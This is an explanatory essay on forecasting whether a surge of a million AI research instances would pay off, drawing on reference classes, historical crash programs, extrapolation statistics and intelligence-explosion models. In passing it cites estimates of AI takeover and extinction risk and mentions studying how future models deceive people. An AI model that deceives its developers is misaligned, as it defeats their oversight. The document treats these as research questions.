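Every case belongs to many classes, and their records can differ enormously. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid to enter. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts at the rodeo paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred, the only Canadian Boy Scout there, is accused of not paying. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent based on everyone at the rodeo, 33 percent based on the Canadians, and 10 percent based on the scouts.

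The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help with Alfred, because neither scouts nor Canadians are a subset of the other, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief.

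Sometimes the classes contain more information together than separately. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a forecaster can often draw a useful conclusion from two conflicting classes without any data on the cases that belong to both. The rodeo numbers are enough to settle Alfred's case. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he paid. The chance that he cheated is zero, which is lower than the rate in any of the three classes.

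Planners have no such totals for research programs. They also have only one case to forecast, since a company will put a million instances on alignment research only once, and a single case is the hardest situation. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier for a hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients, because wherever two statistical models disagree about many patients, the hospital can check which model was wrong and correct it.

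Making the class more specific soon leaves it empty. *Multitudinous outside views* tries to forecast how long the ruler of North Korea will live and narrows the class from dictators to dictators of small countries, then to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Qaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program, which leaves no other members. Similarly, no past program has put a million AI instances on a single research goal, so a planner has to drop some of the case's distinctive features, and the class depends on which ones are dropped.

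### Rival classes in AI forecasting

AI forecasters have argued about this for years. Supporters of the outside view cite Kahneman's work and Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. In Tetlock's research, the most accurate forecasters typically started from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases, and then adjusted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that people invoke the outside view to end a conversation. Others complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the class that favors it.

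The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, so a probability based on past frequencies cannot justify policy. Other forecasters prefer to model AI research in detail. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually slowed, but thinks AI could be an exception because it could in principle do everything. Leading AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

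Forecasts from detailed models can depend heavily on how the model is built. When the group improved its model, the median date for fully automated coding moved back by about three to five years, and the improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found no resolved forecasts against which to check the methods, so forecasters have no record that could show which approach works better. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

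The most thorough attempt to compare the rival classes is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. The paper collects past cases that might indicate how likely it is that AI more capable than people will cause human extinction within fifty years. The table gives the weighted average for each class.

| Class | What its record measures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% |
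| Inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within a class, the result depends on how the estimates are averaged. For the arrival of a capable species, an ordinary weighted average gives 6.7 percent, but a geometric average, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, gives 0.5 percent.

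The figure for inventions is also difficult to estimate because no invention has caused human extinction. A simple frequency would be zero, implying that extinction is impossible. Freitas-Groff avoids this by starting with an assumption about the unknown rate, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), which is about 0.6 percent for 81 inventions and about 6 percent for 7. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption and on which inventions someone considers threatening.

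Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities of human extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle an argument, but the catalogue partly answers the complaint about reference class tennis by showing which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. A person who expects disaster is probably thinking of what humans did to other species, and can then defend that comparison.

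### Five classes for a surge in AI research labor

A planner can build a similar catalogue for a million AI instances. The planner needs to record separately whether each program reached its stated goal and how much its results grew compared with the effort put in. Five kinds of past case seem relevant.

Apollo and the Manhattan Project belong to the class of state crash programs, in which a government put large amounts of money and many people into a hard technical goal. The table adds some less famous examples.

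| Program | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Build an atomic bomb | Succeeded in 1945 |
| American nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946–1961 | Fly a bomber on nuclear power | Canceled after about $1 billion, with no nuclear-powered flight |
| Apollo, 1961–1972 | Land people on the Moon by the end of the 1960s | Succeeded in 1969 |
| Soviet Moon landing, 1964–1974 | Land a cosmonaut on the Moon | Canceled after all four launches of its giant rocket failed |
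| American campaign against cancer, from 1971 | Conquer cancer | Death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–1992 | Build computers that could reason | Missed many of its goals |
| American Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993 | Shield the country from nuclear missiles | No shield after about $30 billion |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Read the human genome | Succeeded two years early |

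Three of the eight programs clearly reached their goals, but the eight are well-known examples rather than a complete list or a random sample, so three-eighths is not a success rate. The programs also differed greatly in size. The cancer campaign is the hardest to score because part of the fall in deaths came from people smoking less. Like alignment research, it also has no clear endpoint.

**Fast budget growth.** Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, from about $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. Universities hired researchers and built laboratories, and then the budget stopped growing. About 30 percent of NIH research grant applications succeeded in 2003, but only 20 percent in 2006. In 2007 the biophysicist Frederick Sachs asked in *The Scientist* why more funding had not led to more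 publications. It was early to judge, since research takes years to publish, and paper counts are a poor measure of medical progress.

Money also buys fewer researchers than it seems to. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of an increase in American government research spending went into higher salaries, because the supply of scientists grows slowly. He concluded that ignoring this could make research policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it was. AI instances draw no salaries, but companies competing for more of them can similarly bid up the price of computing power.

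**The long growth of research effort.** Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared research effort with its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For half a century, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the end of that period, keeping up the pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 41.

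Chip development would presumably have slowed without the extra researchers in these figures. The figures also describe decades of gradual growth, during which the easiest discoveries ran out. A sudden surge might be more productive at first, because plenty of easy problems remain, or less productive, because many workers would start on the same problems at once. Bloom and his coauthors cannot separate these effects, since the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems rose together.

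**Sudden arrivals of trained researchers** are closer to AI instances in one respect, because the newcomers could do research as soon as they arrived. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers published less, and that more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet mathematicians' own papers made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the total.

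Mathematicians need little equipment, so a shortage of laboratories cannot explain this. University posts, journal space and other mathematicians' attention were all limited. AI instances do not need university posts, but the people who check their work also have limited attention.

An earlier group, chemists who fled Nazi Germany, had a more positive effect. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger reported in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés seem to have raised patenting more by attracting new people to those fields than by helping the inventors already there. Both groups brought knowledge that many of their new colleagues lacked. A millionth copy of an AI model adds no knowledge beyond the first copy's, unless the company gives it different information or a different task.

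Machines have long been taking over parts of research, and the benefit has been hard to measure. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri, in an essay for the OECD, describe laboratories where robots took over repetitive jobs such as pipetting. The robots let researchers test more hypotheses, but people had to prepare and supervise the machines, then check and standardize much more data. Automated gene sequencing created a new discipline, bioinformatics. Statistical software saved researchers from calculating by hand, but may also have led many to misuse tests they did not understand.

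*Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) estimates that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many candidate drug molecules a year. Yet from 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Stricter regulation and the need to improve on a growing stock of good drugs contributed to the decline, and automation did not cause it. But making molecules was only one step in finding a drug, so an 800-fold gain in that step did little for the others.

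Earlier machines left the new chores to people, often the most junior researchers in the laboratory, as Flanagan and colleagues note. AI may break with this record because instances can do many of those chores themselves, including cleaning data and supervising other instances. How much this helps depends on whether people can trust instances to check one another's work.

### Selection on success

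People who look for a precedent usually think of Apollo and the Manhattan Project rather than the nuclear-powered bomber. They remember the first two because those programs worked, so a class of cases drawn from memory overstates how often such programs succeed. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose governments have launched 20 crash programs and 5 succeeded, a rate of 25 percent. If people remember 4 of the successes and only 3 of the 15 failures, the success rate among the programs they remember is 4 in 7, or 57 percent. That is more than double the true rate, even though everything they remember is correct.

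The Soviet Moon program is especially informative because it had the same goal as Apollo in the same decade. A superpower also backed it, but it had less money, and its rival design bureaus worked against each other. Comparing the two programs could show why only Apollo succeeded. Apollo's large workforce, clear goal and deadline cannot explain its success by themselves, because the Soviet program had them too.

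A second bias arises because sponsors tend to expand programs that are going well and cancel those that are not, often before they become large. Programs with huge workforces may therefore have a good record partly because early success attracted the workforce. A list of programs with more than 100,000 workers would have this bias even if it included every failure of that size. Planners can avoid it by choosing cases according to what sponsors planned at the start. For example, they might include every program whose sponsors intended to multiply its research staff at least fivefold within five years, whatever size it eventually reached.

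Selection on success is less of a problem for the question of proportional results, because the four classes other than crash programs include ordinary research that nobody remembers as a triumph. But it can affect those classes too. Researchers have studied the German chemists, for example, partly because historians already believed that they had transformed American science.

### Choosing fairly

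Most of these errors come from decisions that people make after they know the results, or don't realize they are making. Five rules reduce the room for them:

1. Fix the outcome measure first. "Reached its stated goal by its original deadline" gives a different record from "produced something useful".
2. Define the class by facts that planners knew when each program began.
3. Search for failures and canceled programs as hard as for successes, and report how many cases have no usable records.
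4. Choose the class, and any weights, before looking at the results.
5. Report the results for several classes, including at least one that counts against the plan.

The fourth rule is hard to follow when everyone knows how Apollo ended. A company could write down its definition of the class and have a historian with no stake in the plan decide which programs fit. Independence also helps guard against deliberate distortion, which Flyvbjerg distinguishes from honest optimism and in which managers compete for funds by understating costs and overstating benefits. People who distort figures on purpose will also distort a reference class. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent auditors to review forecasts, and Park reports that Kahneman, too, expected the outside view to curb deliberate distortion if independent agencies did the checking.

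No rule determines how broad a class should be. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the class matched more features of the new project, but also less reliable, because fewer past projects were left. A planner with 172 roads to compare can narrow the class and still have enough cases. But there are only eight crash programs, and limiting the class to those with a fixed goal and a workforce above 100,000 leaves little besides the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two cases the argument started with.

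### Mixing several classes

A planner who cannot choose between classes can combine them. Each class gets a weight for how likely it is to be the right comparison, and the weights add up to 1. The mixed estimate is

chance of success = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where p is the success rate in each class and w is its weight. Suppose a planner divides crash programs into three groups, with illustrative success rates of 0.7 for fixed engineering goals, 0.3 for scientific discoveries that nobody knew to be possible, and 0.1 for problems with no agreed end point. Alignment research has something in common with all three.

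| Weights (engineering / discovery / no end point) | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.42 + 0.09 + 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Equal | (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 3 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.07 + 0.09 + 0.06 | 0.22 |

The same three success rates give a chance of success from about one in five to slightly better than even. A planner who thinks of alignment as engineering will choose the first row, and one who doubts that anyone could recognize a solution will choose the last. Their disagreement is now about the nature of alignment research, which evidence could help resolve. For example, if researchers agreed on a test that would show whether a model pursues its developers' aims, the last group would deserve less weight.

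The averaging method also matters. With equal weights, the geometric average of the three rates is about 0.28 instead of 0.37, because it gives more influence to the low rate. The formula in the table is the appropriate one if exactly one of the groups is the right comparison and the planner does not know which.

A mixture is a weighted average, so it stays within the range of the rates it combines. No mixture of 99, 33 and 10 percent could have produced the correct answer of zero for Alfred, and a million AI instances could likewise combine features that no past program had together. Classes can also overlap. The Human Genome Project was both a crash program and an early case of automated research, so a planner who counts it in both classes unintentionally gives it extra weight.

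### The verdict on the test claim

The outside view counts against expecting results proportional to the effort put in. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace, chemists who could make 800 times as many molecules did not find drugs more cheaply, and the Soviet mathematicians did not greatly increase the total output of their field. Doubling the NIH's budget brought no obvious surge in publications. Each case has complications, but proportional results could be the normal outcome only if all these cases were misleading in the same direction. A company that still expects proportional results from a million AI instances should explain which feature of AI makes it an exception, and test that feature on a smaller scale.

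Past crash programs show that a very large workforce can sometimes reach a hard goal. Nobody has the complete list of programs needed to calculate a real success rate, and the mixed estimates of 0.22 to 0.52 rest on invented rates. But those estimates do show that a company could defend very different odds without getting any facts wrong, so it should publish its classes and weights with its forecast. Until someone compiles a fuller list, planners have no basis for assuming that programs like Apollo usually succeed.

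## Extrapolating beyond the largest past workforce

Apollo's workforce of about 400,000 is the largest of the past workforces described so far, so any forecast for a million AI instances requires extrapolation, which means applying a relation outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Planners usually plot the results of past cases against workforce size, draw a curve through them, and extend the curve to the larger workforce.

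The planner may have the right kind of curve in slightly the wrong place, and statisticians have a formula for the resulting forecast error. The formula does not include the error that occurs if the true relation bends somewhere beyond the last data point, and that error can be far larger.

### Error around a known line

Suppose a planner has good records of five programs, with about 4,000, 10,000, 32,000, 126,000 and 400,000 workers, and a measure of results that works for all five. The last two sizes match the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and the other three are illustrative. Nobody has such a measure, so this is a best case.

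Because the sizes differ so much, the planner uses base-10 logarithms, which count factors of ten. On this scale 10,000 is 4, a million is 6, and the five headcounts are 3.6, 4.0, 4.5, 5.1 and 5.6. The planner also takes logarithms of the results and fits a straight line.

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the range in which a new case should fall. It is the line's prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, which is

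standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx).

Here s is the typical distance of the past cases from the line, and n is the number of cases. x₀ is the new headcount, x̄ is the average of the past headcounts, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. University of Wisconsin's *Prediction Intervals* divides the error into two parts. The 1 under the root accounts for the amount by which the new case will miss the line, as the past cases did. The other two terms account for the line itself being slightly off. A small error in the line's slope has little effect near the middle of the data, but the effect grows with distance from it.

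The five headcounts average 4.56, and Sxx is 2.612. For a million workers, the multiplier on s is therefore

√(1 + 1/5 + (6 − 4.56)² / 2.612) = √1.994 ≈ 1.41.

The last column of the table shows how far the real result could be from the prediction, in either direction, with 95 percent confidence. It assumes that s is 0.2, which means that past results typically fell within a factor of 1.6 of the line.

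| Workforce | Logarithm | Multiplier on s | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 (the average) | 4.56 | 1.10 | factor of 5 |
| 400,000 | 5.6 | 1.27 | factor of 6 |
| 1 million | 6.0 | 1.41 | factor of 8 |
| 10 million | 7.0 | 1.87 | factor of 15 |

These errors are large mainly because there are only five cases. With so few, the planner has to multiply the standard error by 3.18 to get 95 percent confidence, compared with about 2 in a large sample. The formula is valid only if the new case follows the same straight line as the old ones. It adds only 29 percent to the standard error for going from the average workforce to a million, so a planner who relied on it could underestimate the risk of extrapolating.

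### The convex hull test

*When Can History Be Our Guide?*, by the political scientists King and Zeng (2007), shows how much depends on that condition. It fits a straight line and a gentle curve to the same simulated data. The two are almost indistinguishable within the range of the data but move far apart beyond it, and over much of that stretch the margin of error around one does not include the other. In another example, a straight-line estimate that one more year of education raises a person's salary by $1,000 also implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000, although nobody has data on people who spent that long at school.

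King and Zeng propose checking, before choosing any model, whether the new case lies inside the convex hull of the data. With one variable, the hull is everything between the smallest and largest observed values. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the past cases, plotted as points on a flat board. The hull can be defined for any number of variables, and King and Zeng wrote software to check whether a case lies inside it. Most reasonable curves give similar answers inside the hull, where the researcher is interpolating, but outside it the answer depends much more on which curve the researcher chose.

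On headcount alone, the hull of the five programs runs from 4,000 to 400,000, so a million is outside.

With several variables, a case can be outside the hull even if each of its features is common. King and Zeng tested questions about democracy on data covering many countries and years. The data could not show what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996, because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside the hull, since the data included autocracies much like it. When they switched every full democracy to autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4 percent of the 5,814 cases fell inside. Much published research had been asking such questions without checking whether the cases were inside the hull.

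The same can happen with AI instances. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are well within the range of past headcounts. But if the planner adds a variable for how alike the workers are, the agents fall outside the range of past cases, because no past workforce consisted of copies of one or a few models. Even today's number of instances then requires extrapolation, so a planner should apply the test to every variable that could change the outcome.

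King and Zeng also measure how far outside the hull a case lies, as a share of the range of the data. On the logarithmic scale, a million workers is beyond Apollo by 20 percent of the range, and ten million is beyond it by 70 percent. As a rule of thumb, they count a past case as nearby if it is closer to the new case than the typical distance between two past cases. By that rule, two of the five programs are near enough to provide some evidence about a million workers, but none is near enough for ten million.

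The farther a case is from the data, the more two models can disagree about it. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove this for any two curves that agree at the center of the data and have a limit on how steep they can get:

largest possible disagreement = (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the center,

where L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes of the two curves. For research workforces, the limits can be tighter. On the logarithmic scale, a slope of 1 means that results are proportional to the workforce, and a slope of 0 means that extra workers add nothing. If the true slope is always between 0 and 1, two curves that agree at the average of the five programs can differ by a factor of 28 at a million workers and 275 at ten million. The table's factors of 8 and 15 look small in comparison.

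Fitting the past more closely does not solve this, since both curves may already fit it perfectly. King and Zeng conclude that a researcher needs better data, a better theory or a different question. Distance matters less to someone who already knows the true form of the curve. King and Zeng accept this in their reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, but point out that researchers are usually unsure of the form. Nobody knows it for research workforces, although economists have some theories.

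### Three curves through the same history

Economists usually assume that research input follows a power law,

effective research input = c × N^λ,

where N is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and the exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers contribute twice as much. If it is lower, they contribute less than that, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

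The table compares three curves that are identical up to 400,000 workers. The first has an exponent of 0.8 throughout. In the second, the exponent drops to 0.4 above 400,000. In the third, workers beyond 400,000 add nothing. Research input at 400,000 is set to 1.

| Workforce | Exponent 0.8 throughout | Exponent 0.4 above 400,000 | Ceiling at 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
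| 40,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 million | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1 |

No one could tell these curves apart using data from Apollo or any smaller program. The last row applies to a million instances running around the clock, because they work as many hours as 4.2 million full-time workers. A tenfold increase over Apollo could mean 6.3 times the research input, 2.5 times, or no gain, depending on the curve.

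Even within the range of past data, the exponent is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how fast technology could advance with AI researchers, uses 0.75 for the economy as a whole, so ten times the researchers would provide 5.6 times the input. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has a separate exponent for computer hardware research, applied to spending rather than headcount. At its default of 0.14, ten times the spending would provide 1.4 times the input. Users can set the exponent anywhere from 0.0625 to 1, which would give between 1.2 and 10 times the input.

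One reason for this uncertainty is the problem that Bloom and his coauthors faced, that the number of researchers rose while ideas got harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines both in a standard equation,

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the number of researchers grows steadily, technology ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. If economists assume that researchers never get in one another's way (λ = 1), the American record since 1930 gives a β of 3.1. With λ at 0.75, the paper uses a β of 2.4. For research effort that grows by 4 percent a year, these pairs imply

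1 ÷ 3.1 × 4 = 1.29 percent and 0.75 ÷ 2.4 × 4 = 1.25 percent

technological growth a year. The two versions are practically the same account of the past. But if the workforce suddenly grew tenfold, the first would predict an immediate 10-fold increase in the rate of progress and the second a 5.6-fold increase. Slow growth in the past therefore says little about how much a sudden surge would achieve.

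The choice of data adds to the problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, notes that researchers measure input in dollars or full-time staff and output in patents or productivity, and that each measure has drawbacks. It cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input. That is evidence against an exponent of 1, but it does not show that the exponent stays the same for workforces larger than any in the studies.

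### Trammell's ceiling

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that no exponent can hold for workforces of every size. The argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A country with twice the land, labor and machines can make at least twice as many goods by duplicating everything it did before, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery and a redundant copy. Extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people work on them at the same time, and combine the results. The parallelizability of the research is the extent to which this is possible.

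A power law with an exponent below 1 allows for some duplication, but it still implies that a large enough workforce could make progress at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and each round depends on the one before. Adding engineers alone could not shorten this process enough, but better tools could shorten it; for example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

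Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything researchers use to divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. Whichever input is scarcer sets the limit:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that parallelization technology can absorb).

Suppose a company's tools can usefully coordinate at most 300,000 instances. A million instances would then achieve no more than 300,000 could, so the company would do better to improve its tools than to add instances. Trammell gives the example of agent teams, which Anthropic developed so that many agents can work together on one project.

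He thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If so, research seldom reached the ceiling, and we can learn little from the historical record about where it is. The power law could therefore fit every past case and still fail for a million instances.

Trammell is mainly interested in whether AI could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. What happens next depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

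| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input grows | The usual forecast still holds, because the ceiling never gets in the way |
| More slowly than research input, but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

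Forecasts usually compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research input has grown, and Trammell still considers this comparison informative. If algorithms improved more slowly than research input grew, there would be no explosion in his model either. If they improved faster, any of the three results is possible, and a forecaster also needs to know how quickly parallelization technology improves.

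He gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. Many steps in experiments have to wait for earlier ones. During training, for instance, each small change to a model's numbers starts from the result of the last. More computers allow more experiments to run at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. A company also couldn't skip the steps by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a storage device large enough to hold them.

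The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers need to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results, and fit their work together. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed about it. He calls the present lack of diversity among AI instances a severe limitation.

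*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when advanced AI is within reach of a crash program, makes a similar distinction. Money speeds up a program most when researchers can try several approaches at once and quickly find out which work. It helps less when they must solve one problem before starting the next. The Manhattan Project could build plants for several uranium enrichment methods at once. In alignment research, a company could test many training methods in parallel, but it could not study how the next generation of models deceives people until it had trained one.

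Trammell also discusses the advantages AI instances have over people. They need no onboarding, and they can share code, experiment logs and other results in machine-readable form. They will presumably not leave to start rival companies, as human researchers do. Their intelligence can improve much faster than people's, and because developers can alter a model more easily than a brain, a future team of instances might have more varied ways of thinking than a human team. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. There would still be a limit, which a workforce that kept growing fast enough would eventually reach.

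The ceiling for AI instances could therefore be well above or well below 400,000. The argument shows only that a ceiling exists, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the numbers behind it. He does not conclude that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He proposes measuring how much progress growing numbers of agents make on the same problem in a fixed time.

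The limit that Jones calculated for research in which people still do some of the tasks is another kind of ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for a similar limit when computing power is unlimited:

ceiling = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

L is the amount of human labor, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) plays the same role as Jones's θ. If σ is 0.5, which corresponds to a θ of −1, and AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what the human staff could do alone. A company with 1,000 researchers could then never do the work of more than 100,000, even with ten million AI instances. If AI could do 99 percent of the tasks, the ceiling would be the work of 10 million researchers. This ceiling rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks, whereas Trammell's would remain even if AI could do all of them.

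### Forecasts that extend past returns

Other forecasters are more optimistic about adding researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know how to run twice as many AIs on the same computers. Two AIs then write two papers a month, and four write four, but each doubling requires more papers than the last because ideas get harder to find.

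If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in theory progress would become infinitely fast after eight months.

This model assumes that twice as many AIs always write twice as many papers, which is an exponent of 1. If only the exponent changes, to 0.8, doubling the AIs multiplies their output by 1.74, so each doubling takes 86 percent as long as the last and the explosion takes about 14 months. With an exponent of 0.4, output rises by a factor of only 1.32, so each doubling takes 14 percent longer than the last and progress keeps slowing.

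Eth and Davidson base their forecast on an estimate of r, not on the toy model. Here r is the number of times AI software doubles in performance each time total research to date doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does the research. For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for other kinds of improvement and for a fixed stock of computers, they put r between about 0.5 and 2, so progress could either accelerate or slow down.

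*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer central estimates of r for three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

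These estimates come from past growth in software and research effort, so they already reflect any duplication among past researchers. Some duplication among AI instances is therefore not a good objection to them. Trammell objects that the loss could become much greater in workforces larger than any yet tried. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes a penalty for working in parallel, but uses the same exponent for any number of researchers. Chan and colleagues list duplication and the difficulty of dividing up research as two of the forces that could slow AI progress, and acknowledge that their findings on diminishing returns depend on limited data and simplified models.

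Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland do lower the exponent for a larger workforce. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power:

| Company | Researchers | Working time | Ability of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a future leading company |
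| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp represents 200,000 AI instances that each think 50 times as fast as a person. In one calendar year, they can do what would take the same number of people 50 years.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp similarly adds more and faster researchers, so it should also speed up progress by a factor of at least about 10. His best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks that fewer, slower researchers would greatly slow progress, but that more, faster ones would hardly speed it up, has to explain why today's level is special. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as people could wrongly assume that their own level was the limit and make the same argument about NormalCorp.

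The comparison allows for the growing difficulty of working in parallel by making the second increase in staff much larger. Going from 800 to 4,000 researchers is a fivefold increase, while going from 4,000 to 200,000 is a 50-fold increase. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two as about equally valuable, which is roughly the same as using an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second:

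5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

So the 50-fold increase in headcount multiplies research input by only about 3. If the gains multiply, a 20-fold speed-up requires another factor of 6 from faster thinking and greater ability. At the same exponent, going from 200,000 researchers to a million would multiply input by only 1.6. The comparison therefore supports the case for faster and more capable instances much more strongly than the case for more of them, but the test claim is only about their number.

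The exponent of 0.3 is a cautious guess, and nobody has observed any of the three companies. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that AI researchers have overcome their lack of diversity, one of Trammell's main concerns. They discuss other reasons the two steps might differ. Starting work and switching tasks take time, so people lose more when they have a week instead of a year than when they have a year instead of 50. A few exceptional researchers may also matter more than a high average. Greenblatt still thinks the steps are similar enough to support a large speed-up, but recognizes that experiments could show otherwise.

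### Which variable is out of range

A workforce of a million is outside the range of past headcounts only for a single directed program. A million is only 2.5 times Apollo's payroll, but at least 160 times the Manhattan Project's research staff, which was about 6,000 at most. A million AI researchers would also each need a different research task, whereas thousands of workers at Hanford could do the same job side by side without wasting effort.

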